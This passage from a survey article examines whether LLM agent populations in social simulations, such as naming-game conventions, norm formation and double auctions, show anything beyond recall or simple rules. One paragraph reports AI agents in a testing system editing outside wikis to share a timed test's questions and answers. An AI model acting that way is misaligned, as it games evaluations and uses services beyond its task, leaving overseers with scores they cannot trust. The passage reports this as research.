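- **Profile:** agents differ in background, personality or values.
- **Interaction:** agents respond to one another, not to summaries written by the researcher.
- **Memory:** agents keep and update what they have learned.
- **Minimal control:** prompts do not tell agents to show the behavior under study.
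- **Unawareness:** agents cannot tell what the experiment is testing.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the results with data on people, not only with a theoretical model.

The January 2026 version of the audit covers 42 papers, compared with 350 in the larger version. Two researchers coded each paper independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Eight papers could not be evaluated, and only three of the other 34 met all six requirements. To test unawareness, the researchers showed the prompts to five models, which correctly identified the experiment in 47.6% of cases. The models also classified 65.3% of the prompts as steering the agents too much, whereas the human coders found this in fewer than half of the 34 papers. The results differed partly because the models often flagged assigned personality traits, which the human coders considered a legitimate way to make agents differ.

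The researchers then reran five of the experiments with the principles enforced:

| Experiment | Original prompt | Change | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Told agents to show confirmation bias | Instruction removed | 56.1% believed the news | 32.8% |
| Social balance | Told agents who liked whom | Agents had personalities and inferred relationships from conversation | 60.7% of groups balanced | 34.4% |
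| Telephone game | Told agents to be accurate | Instruction removed | Messages stayed closer to the original | Messages drifted faster |
| Herd effect | Told an agent how many peers chose each answer | Agent inferred their views from discussion | Agent often switched to its peers' answer | Fewer switches, and none in some settings |
| Network growth | Told newcomers how many friends each agent had | Newcomers talked to every agent first | Fit to the expected pattern, R² = 0.56 | R² = 0.93 |

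The fake news experiment gives the clearest evidence that a prompt produced part of a result, because the researchers removed only one instruction. Without it, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.

Social balance is harder to interpret. The psychologist Fritz Heider theorized that groups of three tend toward stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original version, agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning, which is direct evidence of recall. When the researchers tested the principles separately, hiding the purpose of the experiment reduced the share of balanced groups by 26%, and adding personalities reduced it by 14%. But they hid the purpose by no longer telling agents how the other two felt about each other. An agent that does not know whether two others are enemies will find it harder to balance the group, whether or not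 it has read Heider. The herd experiment has the same weakness, since peers' opinions are harder to identify in a discussion than in a list of votes.

Whether 34.4% is low also depends on the rate expected by chance. Three agents have six attitudes toward one another, which gives 64 possible combinations. If every friendship or hostility must be mutual, only 5 of the 64 are balanced (7.8%), and the agents remain far above chance. If two agents count as enemies whenever either dislikes the other, 55 are balanced (86%), and even the original result is below chance.

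Network growth is the exception among the five. The expected pattern, a few agents with very many friends, became clearer when newcomers could not see who was popular. A comparison with newcomers who choose friends at random would still be useful, because agents that join early have more time to collect friends.

### Disguising the game and changing its payoffs

Barrie and Törnberg expect models to recognize the structure of a famous game even if researchers replace the names of its options with unusual symbols. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, similarly warn that models can infer a scenario and use what they know about it even after researchers remove identifying details.

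A more informative test changes the payoffs so that the remembered behavior is no longer the best choice. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this with twelve open models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In the usual ultimatum game over 100 points, people tend to reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earned more than accepting it. A model that repeated the human result would accept an offer of 37, while a model that maximized its points would reject it.

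Both kinds of model reject offers below 30 and accept offers above 40, so only offers in between can distinguish them. In the first version of the experiment, seven of nine models never received such an offer, because the same model played both roles. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points and compared the lowest offer it would accept in the two versions of the game:

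| Acceptance threshold when rejection paid 40 points | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Moved to where the payoffs required | 1 |
| Moved in the right direction but missed that level | 2 |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| Appeared for the first time, close to the human threshold | 1 |
| Never appeared | 3 |

Qwen3-32B, the model that acquired a human-like threshold, is the most likely to be repeating what it has read. It rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting those two would have earned more. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating always earned more, it never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. This resembles the last-round defection familiar from the standard game, but here the model had nothing to gain by defecting.

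Most of the other failures do not look like recall. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, taking 10 points when it could have had 40. A model that ignores new payoffs may be repeating a remembered result or may not be responding to the payoffs at all. The one model that got the threshold right was the only one trained specifically for reasoning. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so frontier models may well do better.

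Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognized the games, and their answers did not predict how they behaved. Bin Tareaf first concluded that agents in a naming game agreed instantly by recalling a convention, but they had all seen the names in the same order. In another control, where each agent saw a different order, most populations still agreed but took longer, so Bin Tareaf concluded that some negotiation had taken place.

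An invented game would prevent models from recalling a known result, but researchers would have to collect any human data for comparison themselves. An easier option is to choose an obscure game and check that models do not know it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes asking twelve models to explain the bluffing game Liar's Bar without making anything up. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 said that they did not know it, and GPT-4.1 described a different game. However, even a model unfamiliar with Liar's Bar has been trained on a great deal of text about bluffing.

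### Agents that never meet

A researcher can also keep the game and the prompt the same but remove the other agents. An isolated copy of an agent has the same training data and instructions as the original. If it behaves the same way, interaction is not needed to explain the behavior.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, ran this control with groups of eight copies of a Qwen model. Each copy received one of two private briefs about how to divide a budget. Some groups then held 30 rounds of paired conversations. In others, each copy spent the 30 rounds writing privately about the same problem, with the same number of calls to the model. Before and after, all copies completed a personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The table shows the average change in their answers, added up over five traits:

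| Condition | Grant budget | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| No brief and no activity | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| Brief only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Brief and private writing | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Brief and conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Compared with the brief alone, conversation increased the change by about 0.92 in the first scenario and 0.91 in the second. Private writing produced 75% and 78% of that increase without a partner. The differences between conversation and writing, 0.23 and 0.20, were not statistically significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39). But the experiment had only eight conversation runs and five writing runs per scenario, and the confidence intervals allow for an additional effect of conversation of up to about 0.5.

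The first row shows how much of the change could be noise. Copies that did nothing between the two questionnaires changed their answers by about one point in total, because the model chooses its words partly at random. When Zheng and colleagues removed this randomness, copies with only a brief gave identical answers both times, while those that had conversed still changed by 1.2 and 1.1 points. The researchers did not repeat this test with the private writers.

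The paper's title attributes the change to social interaction, but most of it may come from writing at length about anything. The copies' descriptions of their views on the budget are better evidence that interaction had an effect, because their wording became more similar within groups that conversed but not among copies that wrote alone.

Private writing matches how much an agent writes, but not what it reads. A stricter control would show isolated agents the messages from another group's conversation without letting them reply. If they changed as much as agents in a live conversation, reading would be enough to explain the effect. Even a clear difference between isolated and interacting agents would not fully rule out recall. A model may have learned from its training data that people tend to give in to a majority, and may act on this only when it meets one.

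### Controlling the training data

In principle, researchers could settle the question by training a model on text that contains no trace of the experiment. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that anything less can fully exclude data leakage. Few researchers can train a capable model from scratch, but some can search the training data of an open model.

A search for matching phrases is not enough to show that a model has never seen a test question, because standard filters miss duplicates that are worded differently. The study *soft contamination* searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for test questions by comparing meaning instead of wording. It found equivalents of 76% of the questions in one programming test and all the questions in another. Training on such equivalents raised test scores by up to 22 percentage points.

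Social conventions would be even harder to filter out than programming problems. Researchers would have to remove papers on the naming game and every textbook chapter, lecture and online discussion that explains why people benefit from using the same word or driving on the same side of the road.

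## Whether shared conventions exceed a simple naming rule

Agents can form shared conventions without having read anything about conventions. The standard demonstration is the naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in 1995 and Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues reduced to a minimal version in 2006.

### The minimal naming game

Each agent keeps a list of names for the same object, and every list starts empty. The game then repeats four steps:

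1. The computer picks two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer.
2. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer already has that name, both agents delete all their other names.
4. If the hearer does not have it, the hearer adds it to its list.

Three agents might reach agreement like this:

| Speaker and hearer | Name | Ana's list | Ben's list | Cal's list |
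|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to Ben | F (invented) | F | F | – |
| Cal to Ben | J (invented) | F | F, J | J |
| Ben to Ana | F | F | F | J |
| Ana to Cal | F | F | F | J, F |
| Ben to Cal | F | F | F | F |

In the third pairing, Ben could just as easily have said J, and J might then have won. Baronchelli's *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* presents the model as an explanation of how conventions can arise without a central authority. The model's agents need only a list and a rule for updating it.

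They do need the list, however. Without memory, agents that choose uniformly among ten names would go on matching only 10% of the time.

### Twenty-four LLM agents and ten names

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the experiment that Barrie and Törnberg criticized. They paired 24 copies of one LLM at random, and the members of each pair simultaneously chose from ten letters. Each agent's prompt contained the payoffs and a record of its last five pairings, but did not mention a wider population. The program shuffled the list of letters every time so that agents could not agree by picking the first one.

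The researchers tested Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and averaged each model's success curve over 40 runs. Each round had as many pairings as there were agents, so each agent played about twice per round. At first, paired agents rarely chose the same name. By about round 15, populations of every model except Llama-2 had settled on one name. Populations of 200 agents took a similar number of rounds to agree.

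Memoryless random choice cannot explain this result, and for Claude and Llama-2, neither can a shared preference. Agents running these two models showed no significant preference among the ten letters on their first choice, so copies that never interacted would have matched only about 10% of the time, and the agreement must have come from interaction. The evidence is weaker when agents choose from the whole alphabet, because individual agents overwhelmingly choose A before interacting.

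The minimal naming game also reaches agreement. Ashery and colleagues plotted its average success rate over 10,000 runs and found that the game captured the dynamics of the LLM populations. They compared the two by eye, but this is enough to show that convergence alone does not distinguish LLM agents from agents with a list of names and a deletion rule.

In Bin Tareaf's experiments, the LLM populations that converged did so 2 to 28 times faster than the minimal naming game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. Speed might therefore distinguish them from that game, but it is not evidence of intelligence, because a different simple rule could also be faster.

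### Did the program delete names for the agents?

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the program made agreement almost inevitable. After a match, the minimal game deletes every other name from both lists, which makes another match on the same name more likely. They pointed to a line in the study's code that does this and called the LLMs' later choice of that name trivial.

Flint Ashery and colleagues defended the deletion rule as an integral part of the game, which still leaves open how pairs that have settled on different names come to agree. They also pointed out that deletion treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why some names win more often than others.

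Their reply implies that the LLM agents used the deletion rule, but the evidence suggests that they did not:

- Ashery and colleagues describe a memory that holds the last five pairings and a prompt that offers every name each time.
- Their table of early choices includes agents that failed with one name, succeeded with another and still had both pairings in memory.
- Agents abandoned a successful name in 0.6% of cases, which would be impossible if the program had deleted the alternatives.
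- Barrie's GitHub account holds a copy of the code. Its README, cjbarrie's *AI-norms*, says that the file containing the disputed line generates data for the theoretical game, and lists a separate script for running the LLM agents.

The README does not specify whether the LLM scripts also use that file, but the deletion rule probably shaped the theoretical curve and not the LLM populations.

Without deletion, a population does not automatically agree. After one pairing with two names available, Llama-3.1 agents almost always chose the name their partner had just used (98% of the time, averaged over the four possible histories). If they had followed only this rule, a pair that disagreed would have swapped names, so the number of agents using each name would never have changed and the population would never have agreed.

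A slightly longer memory solves this problem. Suppose each agent uses the name that most of its last five partners used. If 60% of choices are the name M, an agent whose memory is a random sample of those choices has a 68% chance of choosing M. Once memories have filled with the new choices, M's share rises to 81%, and after they fill again, to 95%. This rule doesn't need a deletion step or a language model.

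### Names that win too often

A rule that treats all names alike has to let each of them win equally often. Ashery and colleagues tested this with two names, Q and M. They also measured how many "committed" agents, which always use the other name, it took to overturn an established convention. *The Dynamics of Social Conventions in LLM populations* (2024), a preprint of the study, gives the raw counts:

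| Model | First choices for M | Runs won by M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the models had a statistically significant preference in its first choice. Yet M won every run with both Llama-3 models. If the two names had equal chances, the same name would win all 40 runs about once in 550 billion experiments. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, because the population comes to favor a name that its members do not favor at the start.

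The evidence is weaker in some cases. If both names were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 would occur about 8% of the time. The same number of committed agents also overturned either name in Claude populations, so Claude's two-name results are compatible with a rule that treats both names alike. For Llama-3, the preprint also reports a collective bias with the names F and J, but F won only 24 of 40 runs, and equal chances would produce a split at least that uneven 27% of the time.

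Where collective bias is clear, it comes from how agents respond to their history. For example, after a Llama-3.1 agent played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the two names were swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have chosen Q as often as it had chosen M before the swap. A test of agents' first choices cannot detect this asymmetry because it appears only after they have had some experience.

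This does not require instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. A version of Llama-3.1 without it chose almost evenly between two random strings at first, but favored one by 63% to 37% after one pairing.

Committed minorities overturned conventions in all four language models, but this can also happen in populations that follow simple rules. Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical models in which the necessary minority is between 10% and 40%, and an experiment with people that found 25%. More unusually, the size of the necessary minority depended heavily on which name was established. In Llama-3 populations, one committed agent among 48 could overturn Q, while overturning M took six. In Llama-3.1 populations, agents abandoned Q even without any committed agents.

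### An LLM reduced to a table

Three of the same researchers later studied larger populations with Romualdo Pastor-Satorras. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) replaced each agent with a lookup table to avoid calling an LLM for every choice.

With two words and a memory of five pairings, an agent can have 1,365 different memories: one empty memory, four after the first pairing, 16 after the second, and so on up to 1,024 after five. The researchers gave the LLM a prompt describing each memory and recorded in a table the probability that it would choose each word. In the simulation, an agent looks up its current memory, draws a word with the listed probability and adds the result to its memory. When the memory is full, the oldest pairing drops out, but no step specifically deletes the losing word.

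The tables closely match live models. The preprint *Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025) compares each of 64 table entries with 1,000 live answers. Four entries differed significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. Populations of live LLM agents also chose each word about as often as populations of table agents did.

This match shows that agents need only respond to their own recent history to produce the collective result. The table agents cannot plan ahead, form a theory of the population or notice that their partners keep changing. If the LLM agents did any of these things, it had no visible effect on the outcome.

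But a lookup table is not a zero-intelligence baseline. The LLM supplied all 1,365 entries, so the table may contain the results of whatever understanding the model has, much as a printed multiplication table contains the results of arithmetic. To show that the pattern does not require intelligence, researchers would need to reproduce it with a short rule written without consulting the model.

The experiments also gave the models little opportunity to reason. The researchers prompted the models to think step by step, but deliberately required the chosen word before the reasons so that a model's explanation could not influence its choice. The results therefore might not hold for agents that deliberate first. In one variant, agents exchanged short justifications and kept them in memory. Collective bias still appeared and grew with population size, but the researchers have not fully tested whether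 reversals also occur.

### What the minimal game misses

Flint and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 24 agents for each of eleven word pairs and four models: GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. They compared the results with a version of the minimal game in which an agent that holds both words says one of them with a fixed probability p. Three effects appeared in the LLM populations:

| Effect | Example | In the minimal game? |
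|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Agents lean toward "Mexican" over "American", and populations choose it even more often | Yes |
| Creation | Agents are neutral between "White" and "African", but populations favor "African" | No |
| Reversal | Agents lean toward "straight" over "gay", but populations favor "gay" | No |

A short calculation shows why the minimal game can only amplify a bias. Let a and b be the shares of agents that hold only word A or only word B, and let c be the share that hold both. If a and b are equal, A's lead in number of agents changes in one pairing by an average of

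2 × (2p − 1) × c × (a + c)

Neither word gains on average if p is ½, but A does if p is above ½, whatever has happened before. For example, with p = 0.6, 40% of agents holding each word alone and 20% holding both, A gains about 0.05 agents per pairing, or just over one agent in 24 pairings. Because p never changes, the game cannot create or reverse a preference.

Phi-4 populations came closest to the minimal game but still diverged strongly from it for five of the eleven word pairs. Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations settled on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", even though individual agents of all four models started with nearly the same preference.

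Weak tendencies usually became certain outcomes as groups grew. GPT-4o populations chose "African" over "White" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and essentially all runs with 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White"). Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. A few combinations never settled, with large Llama populations failing to agree on "old" or "young" and on "less" or "more".

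In the minimal naming game with biased agents, the outcome also becomes more certain as the group grows, so this effect is not specific to LLMs. Chance matters less in larger groups, so a small but consistent advantage decides the outcome more often.

### A slightly richer rule

The minimal game may fail to reproduce creation and reversal only because its bias is fixed. A rule whose bias depends on memory can produce both. Suppose that agents follow these instructions:

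- Make the first choice at random.
- After that, use the word that your last partner used.
- If your last two pairings both failed, use M instead.

Two agents that match keep their word, and two that disagree normally swap. The exception is an agent that plays M and has now failed twice in a row. It keeps M while its partner adopts M, so M gains an agent. M never loses one, and it eventually wins unless every agent's first choice was Q. If q is the probability of choosing Q first and N is the number of agents, then

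probability that M wins = 1 − q^N

| Number of agents | Neutral first choice (q = 50%) | First choice favors Q (q = 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (first choice only) | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 75% | 36% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 59.0% |
| 24 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

The middle column shows a bias arising among neutral agents. The right column shows a reversal that appears only in groups of four or more, much as Llama's appeared only in groups of six or more. The third instruction exaggerates a tendency in the real data. Llama-3.1 was more likely to choose M next in both of the two-failure histories that Ashery and colleagues list for it.

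Creation and reversal therefore do not require intelligence, but the LLMs may have used something more complex than this toy rule. The rule also does not predict which word a given model will favor, so researchers still have to measure that. A direct test would fit a rule with two or three adjustable numbers to each lookup table, then check whether populations that follow it reproduce the results for all 44 combinations of model and word pair.

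A compact rule has worked in a related experiment. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told agents what everyone else in their group thought and asked them to support one of two opinions. The agents had no memory and earned no reward for agreeing. Across nine LLMs and 100 pairs of opinions, almost all the choices followed one formula:

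P = ½ × {1 + tanh[β × (m + h)]}

P is the probability of choosing the first opinion, and m is that opinion's lead, from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their bias. Physicists use the same formula for the atoms in a magnet. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only 6% of the time when 90% of the group supports the other opinion. A population can therefore keep an opinion that its members would not favor if the group were evenly divided.

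The formula could produce collective bias in a naming game if agents that are neutral when alone acquire a nonzero h once they see others' choices. Nobody has yet fitted the formula to Flint and colleagues' tables, which come from agents that see only one partner at a time.

### Conventions by luck

In neutral models of culture, people copy one another at random and occasionally invent something new, without even a tendency to follow the majority. These models reproduce how common different baby names, pottery decorations and pop songs are and how quickly they go out of fashion.

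Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, proposes a neutral baseline for LLM naming games. Each agent has a probability of saying each name. A speaker draws one name, and the listener shifts its own probabilities toward it:

new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × (1 for the name heard, 0 for the others)

If α is 0.2 and a listener is evenly divided between "Cat" and "Dog", hearing "Cat" once raises its probability of saying "Cat" to 60%. It is then more likely to pass "Cat" on, so one arbitrary choice can grow into a convention. Tanaka calls this process memetic drift. If speakers could transmit their exact probabilities instead of a single word, an evenly divided population would stay evenly divided.

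In a game without rewards, groups of eight GPT-4o agents sometimes settled on "Cat" and sometimes on "Dog". Groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat", because drift weakens as a group grows and a slight preference can then determine the outcome. A single run with a small group is therefore weak evidence of what a model prefers.

Drift, or random copying, is too slow to explain how quickly agents agreed in the games with rewards. In Tanaka's model, the number of rounds needed for agreement grows in proportion to group size, so 1,000 agents need about 100 times as many rounds as 10 agents. In the populations of Flint and colleagues, the typical time to agreement grew only with the logarithm of group size, as in the minimal naming game, and eventually leveled off. These agents did more than copy at random, but apparently no more than agents with a simple coordination rule.

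Neutral baselines are also useful when researchers let LLM strategies evolve. In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, the most successful half of the agents survived each generation and advised their replacements. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, but the design could not rule out that rewriting strategies would have increased cooperation even without selection. To address this problem, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition in which success does not determine who survives. If a trait also spreads in that condition, selection is not needed to explain it.

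### Copying outside the laboratory

In May and June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's testing system found they could edit several small German wikis and used them to share questions and answers from a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyzes the edits made under 1,201 usernames. Nobody had told the agents what to call themselves, yet they built names such as "Sector61ScoutJan12" from only 256 distinct pieces.

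The researchers compared these names with a neutral model. Each simulated newcomer builds a name from three pieces, with a 93% chance of copying each piece from the last 30 names and a 7% chance of inventing it. The model produced 252 distinct pieces on average, and its most popular piece appeared in 477 names, compared with 432 in the real data. The 7% invention rate was an adjustable parameter, but it is close to the 6% of pieces in the record that had never appeared before.

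A good match in frequencies does not prove that the agents copied one another. Agents that share a model might all think of "Agent" and "Helper", and agents with the same task might all think of "OECD". The changing fashions are better evidence of copying, since a fixed habit would not make "Watcher" common one day and "Scout" common three days later, though changing tasks could also explain the shift.

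The wording of the agents' notes provides a stronger test. For example, agents called the fourth round of a test either "R4" or "#4", which were conventions of the wiki and not ordinary English. Across 17 choices like this, agents tended to use each form about as often as it already appeared on the page. When the page and the most recent uses elsewhere on the wiki favored different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time. A model of this copying also reproduced the agreement within pages and the differences between them. Two uses were more likely to match if they were on the same page, by 15 percentage points in the model and 19 in the data.

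Copying can therefore explain much of this population's shared vocabulary, but not how the agents realized that a wiki could help them pass the test or why they began leaving answers for others.

Researchers are now also limiting which agents can meet. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places 16 LLM agents on networks where each plays only with three neighbors. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) runs the lookup tables of Flint and colleagues on networks. If such populations split into local conventions, researchers should first check whether minimal agents on the same network also split.

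### Norms that need enforcement

In a naming game, an agent that says J when everyone else says F loses points, so the convention needs no outside enforcement. Many social norms are different because people can gain by breaking them.

Suppose four players can each put 10 points into a shared fund, which doubles the total and divides it equally. Each contribution returns only 5 points to the player who made it, so everyone is tempted to keep their points, although all four gain if everyone contributes. A fine of 6 points for not contributing would remove the temptation. But if a player must give up 2 points to impose a fine, each would prefer that someone else do it.

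One way to sustain a norm is a "metanorm", a rule that people should also punish those who fail to punish violators. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) reports that LLM agents developed metanorms through conversation alone. However, metanorms do not necessarily require language. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose work inspired the experiment, studied them in 1986 with simulated agents that had only two traits, boldness and vengefulness.

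Naming rules are the wrong baseline for norms about whether to contribute money or keep it. Agents that copy the most common behavior could settle on either, and agents that copy whoever earned the most would often learn to keep the money. A fair baseline has to include punishment and its cost.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) studies LLM agents alongside rule-based agents in a setting with punishment. The rule-based agents copy strategies that earned more, with small random changes. The LLM agents propose norms in words, vote on them, and receive the winning norm in later prompts. The two groups differ in how they learn as well as in whether they use a language model. The vote also gives the LLM population a central institution, which neither the naming game nor the wiki had. To isolate the language model's contribution, researchers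 could let rule-based agents vote on a fixed menu of norms and receive the winner in the same way.

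## Whether LLM traders do better than random traders

Markets allow a more exact comparison than conventions, because researchers can calculate the best possible outcome and know roughly how close random traders come to it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes from Gode and Sunder's results that market structure matters more than the traders' sophistication, and will matter even more when the traders are software. Experiments with LLM agents confirm that rules matter a great deal, but also suggest that agents trying to maximize profit can do badly in the kind of auction where random traders do well.

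### Smith's market with LLM agents

The human benchmark comes from Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*. In the first test, eleven buyers had values from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers had costs over the same range. Traders called out offers, and anyone on the other side could accept. In equilibrium, six units trade at $2.00, for a total gain of $7.50. Smith measured how far prices strayed from equilibrium with the coefficient

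α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of trade prices around the equilibrium price P₀. An α of 10 means that prices typically lie about 20 cents from $2.00.

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, gave the same values and costs to 22 LLM agents. Each market had five rounds of 300 turns. On every turn, the computer picked a random agent that had not yet traded in that round and let it post a price. A new bid had to beat the standing bid, and if it reached the standing ask, the two agents traded at the ask. The same rules applied to sellers in reverse. Agents saw the full history of offers, and their instructions were to maximize profit. The researchers ran ten markets with each of three models:

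| Traders | Trades per round | Efficiency | α in round 1 | α in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2–3.8 | 36–67% | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3–5.4 | 58–83% | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5–6.2 | 79–91% | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| People (Smith) | 5–7 | Not reported | 11.8 | 3.5 |

The efficiency figures for human traders are missing, but Smith's records of who traded let us put limits on them. In the last period, the six buyers and six sellers who should have traded all did, and nobody else did, so efficiency was 100%. In the fourth period, one extra buyer and one extra seller traded, which limits efficiency to 93%. Each of the first three periods had only five trades, so efficiency was between 67% and 100%.

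The smallest model came closest to the human results. Struski and colleagues call this surprising but caution that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size.

### One cent at a time

Most of the LLM agents' new quotes improved on the standing quote by a single cent, and GPT-5.4 agents rarely accepted an offer until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. Trading this way uses up turns quickly. Suppose the standing bid is $1.75 and the standing ask is $2.25. Closing the gap takes 50 one-cent steps, but only 12 of the 22 traders can take such a step without risking a loss, so the first trade takes about 92 turns. If the gap reopens to 50 cents after each trade, the second trade takes 100 turns and the third about 113, because fewer of the remaining traders can improve the quotes. Three trades then fill the round, which matches the average number of trades in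 GPT-5.4 markets.

The agents knew that orders were capped, but the prompt did not include the size of the cap. They might have worked it out after the first round, since the turns in the history were numbered. Smith, by contrast, called for final offers once or twice before closing the market. Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might produce more trades, but argue that a slow market is less efficient while traders wait.

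One-cent steps also change who trades. Among random traders, the buyer with the highest value tends to bid highest and therefore to trade early. Among agents that add one cent, a buyer with a value of $3.25 and one with a value of $2.25 both bid $1.76, so which of them gets the unit is random. If each trade paired a random buyer and seller from the six of each who should trade, expected efficiency would be the number of trades divided by six. That gives 50% for GPT-5.4 and 71% for Gemini, close to their actual averages of 53% and 70%. High-value buyers and low-cost sellers in these markets apparently had little of the advantage they have among random traders. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 87%, below the calculated 96%, probably because some traders who should have stayed out also traded.

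Reluctance to accept offers does not explain every difference. Gemini agents accepted offers across an average gap of about 50 cents, and GPT-5.4 mini's buyers across about 25 cents, yet Gemini completed fewer trades. GPT-5.4 mini's buyers did improve their offers in larger jumps. Nearly 40% of their improvements exceeded 25 cents, while over 90% of its sellers' improvements were one cent. Supply and demand mirror each other in this market, so this difference between buyers and sellers must come from the model or the wording of its prompts.

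### How random traders perform in similar markets

Struski and colleagues did not run random traders. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* provides a rough benchmark by simulating 200 random traders who never trade at a loss. When each trade cancelled all remaining quotes and let the traders who had made them quote again, efficiency averaged 91% over 500 runs and never fell below 75.9%. GPT-5.4 mini's best round matched that average. All five of GPT-5.4's round averages and four of Gemini's were below the 75.9% minimum.

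This comparison is loose because the two markets differed. The random market was much larger, which makes its results less variable, and its values and costs were drawn at random. Struski's agents had to improve on the standing quote, and their rounds could end while profitable trades remained.

Brewer and Ratan (2017), in *The Double Auction Market and Inequality*, used rules closer to Struski's. Each new quote had to beat the best existing one, and quotes stayed in the market after other traders' deals. With 40 random traders and symmetric supply and demand, efficiency was consistent with the competitive prediction. A market that keeps old quotes can therefore work well for random traders if they have enough time.

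Brewer and Ratan then replaced some random traders with "snipers", programs that wait while others negotiate and accept an offer once the gap between the best bid and the best ask is small. A sniper had won a tournament among 30 trading programs. But once the share of snipers passed a threshold, efficiency fell far below the competitive level.

Profit-seeking can lower efficiency in the same way among LLM agents. If the standing ask is $2.00, a random buyer with a value of $3.25 bids enough to accept it on 38% of its turns. A buyer trying to maximize profit raises a standing bid of $1.50 to only $1.51. This is reasonable for a buyer that expects more chances to trade, but if everyone does it, the round ends before many of them can.

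Profit-seeking does not always cause this loss. *Markups in double auction markets* (2007) simulates sellers who add a fixed markup to their costs and buyers who subtract one from their values. In markets with many traders, the markup that no trader could gain by changing was very close to the most efficient one. So the loss in Struski's markets probably depends on the combination of tiny steps and limited time.

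A random trader may also be the wrong baseline for GPT-5.4. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Cliff, 2021) discusses a fixed rule called "Shaver", which improves the best quote by the smallest possible amount unless that would risk a loss. In some markets, Shaver outperforms programs that learn. Struski and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could run both Shaver and random traders for the same 300 turns. If Shaver produced as few trades as GPT-5.4, a fixed rule would be enough to explain the slow market.

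### When each trader gets one chance

LLM agents look better when they cannot keep revising their quotes. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested four models under five sets of trading rules, with four buyers whose values were 100, 90, 70 and 50 and four sellers whose costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. In the continuous double auction, each agent acted only once per period. GPT-5 achieved 89.1% efficiency, Claude Sonnet 4.5 81.4%, GPT-5 mini 80.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 35.2%. Random traders who quote only once average 49.7% in the 200-trader simulation, so three of the four models were probably well above the random level and one was below it.

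Chupilkin's bilateral bargaining market allows an exact comparison. The computer pairs buyers with sellers at random, each names one price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. If random traders refuse losses and sellers ask no more than 100, the formula from the four-trader market gives each pair's chance of trading, with 100 instead of 12 as the highest ask. Multiplying each pair's probability by its gain and averaging over all pairings gives an expected total of 21.4, out of a possible 120. A fixed rule, "always quote your own value or cost", does much better, because every pair that can gain from trading does so:

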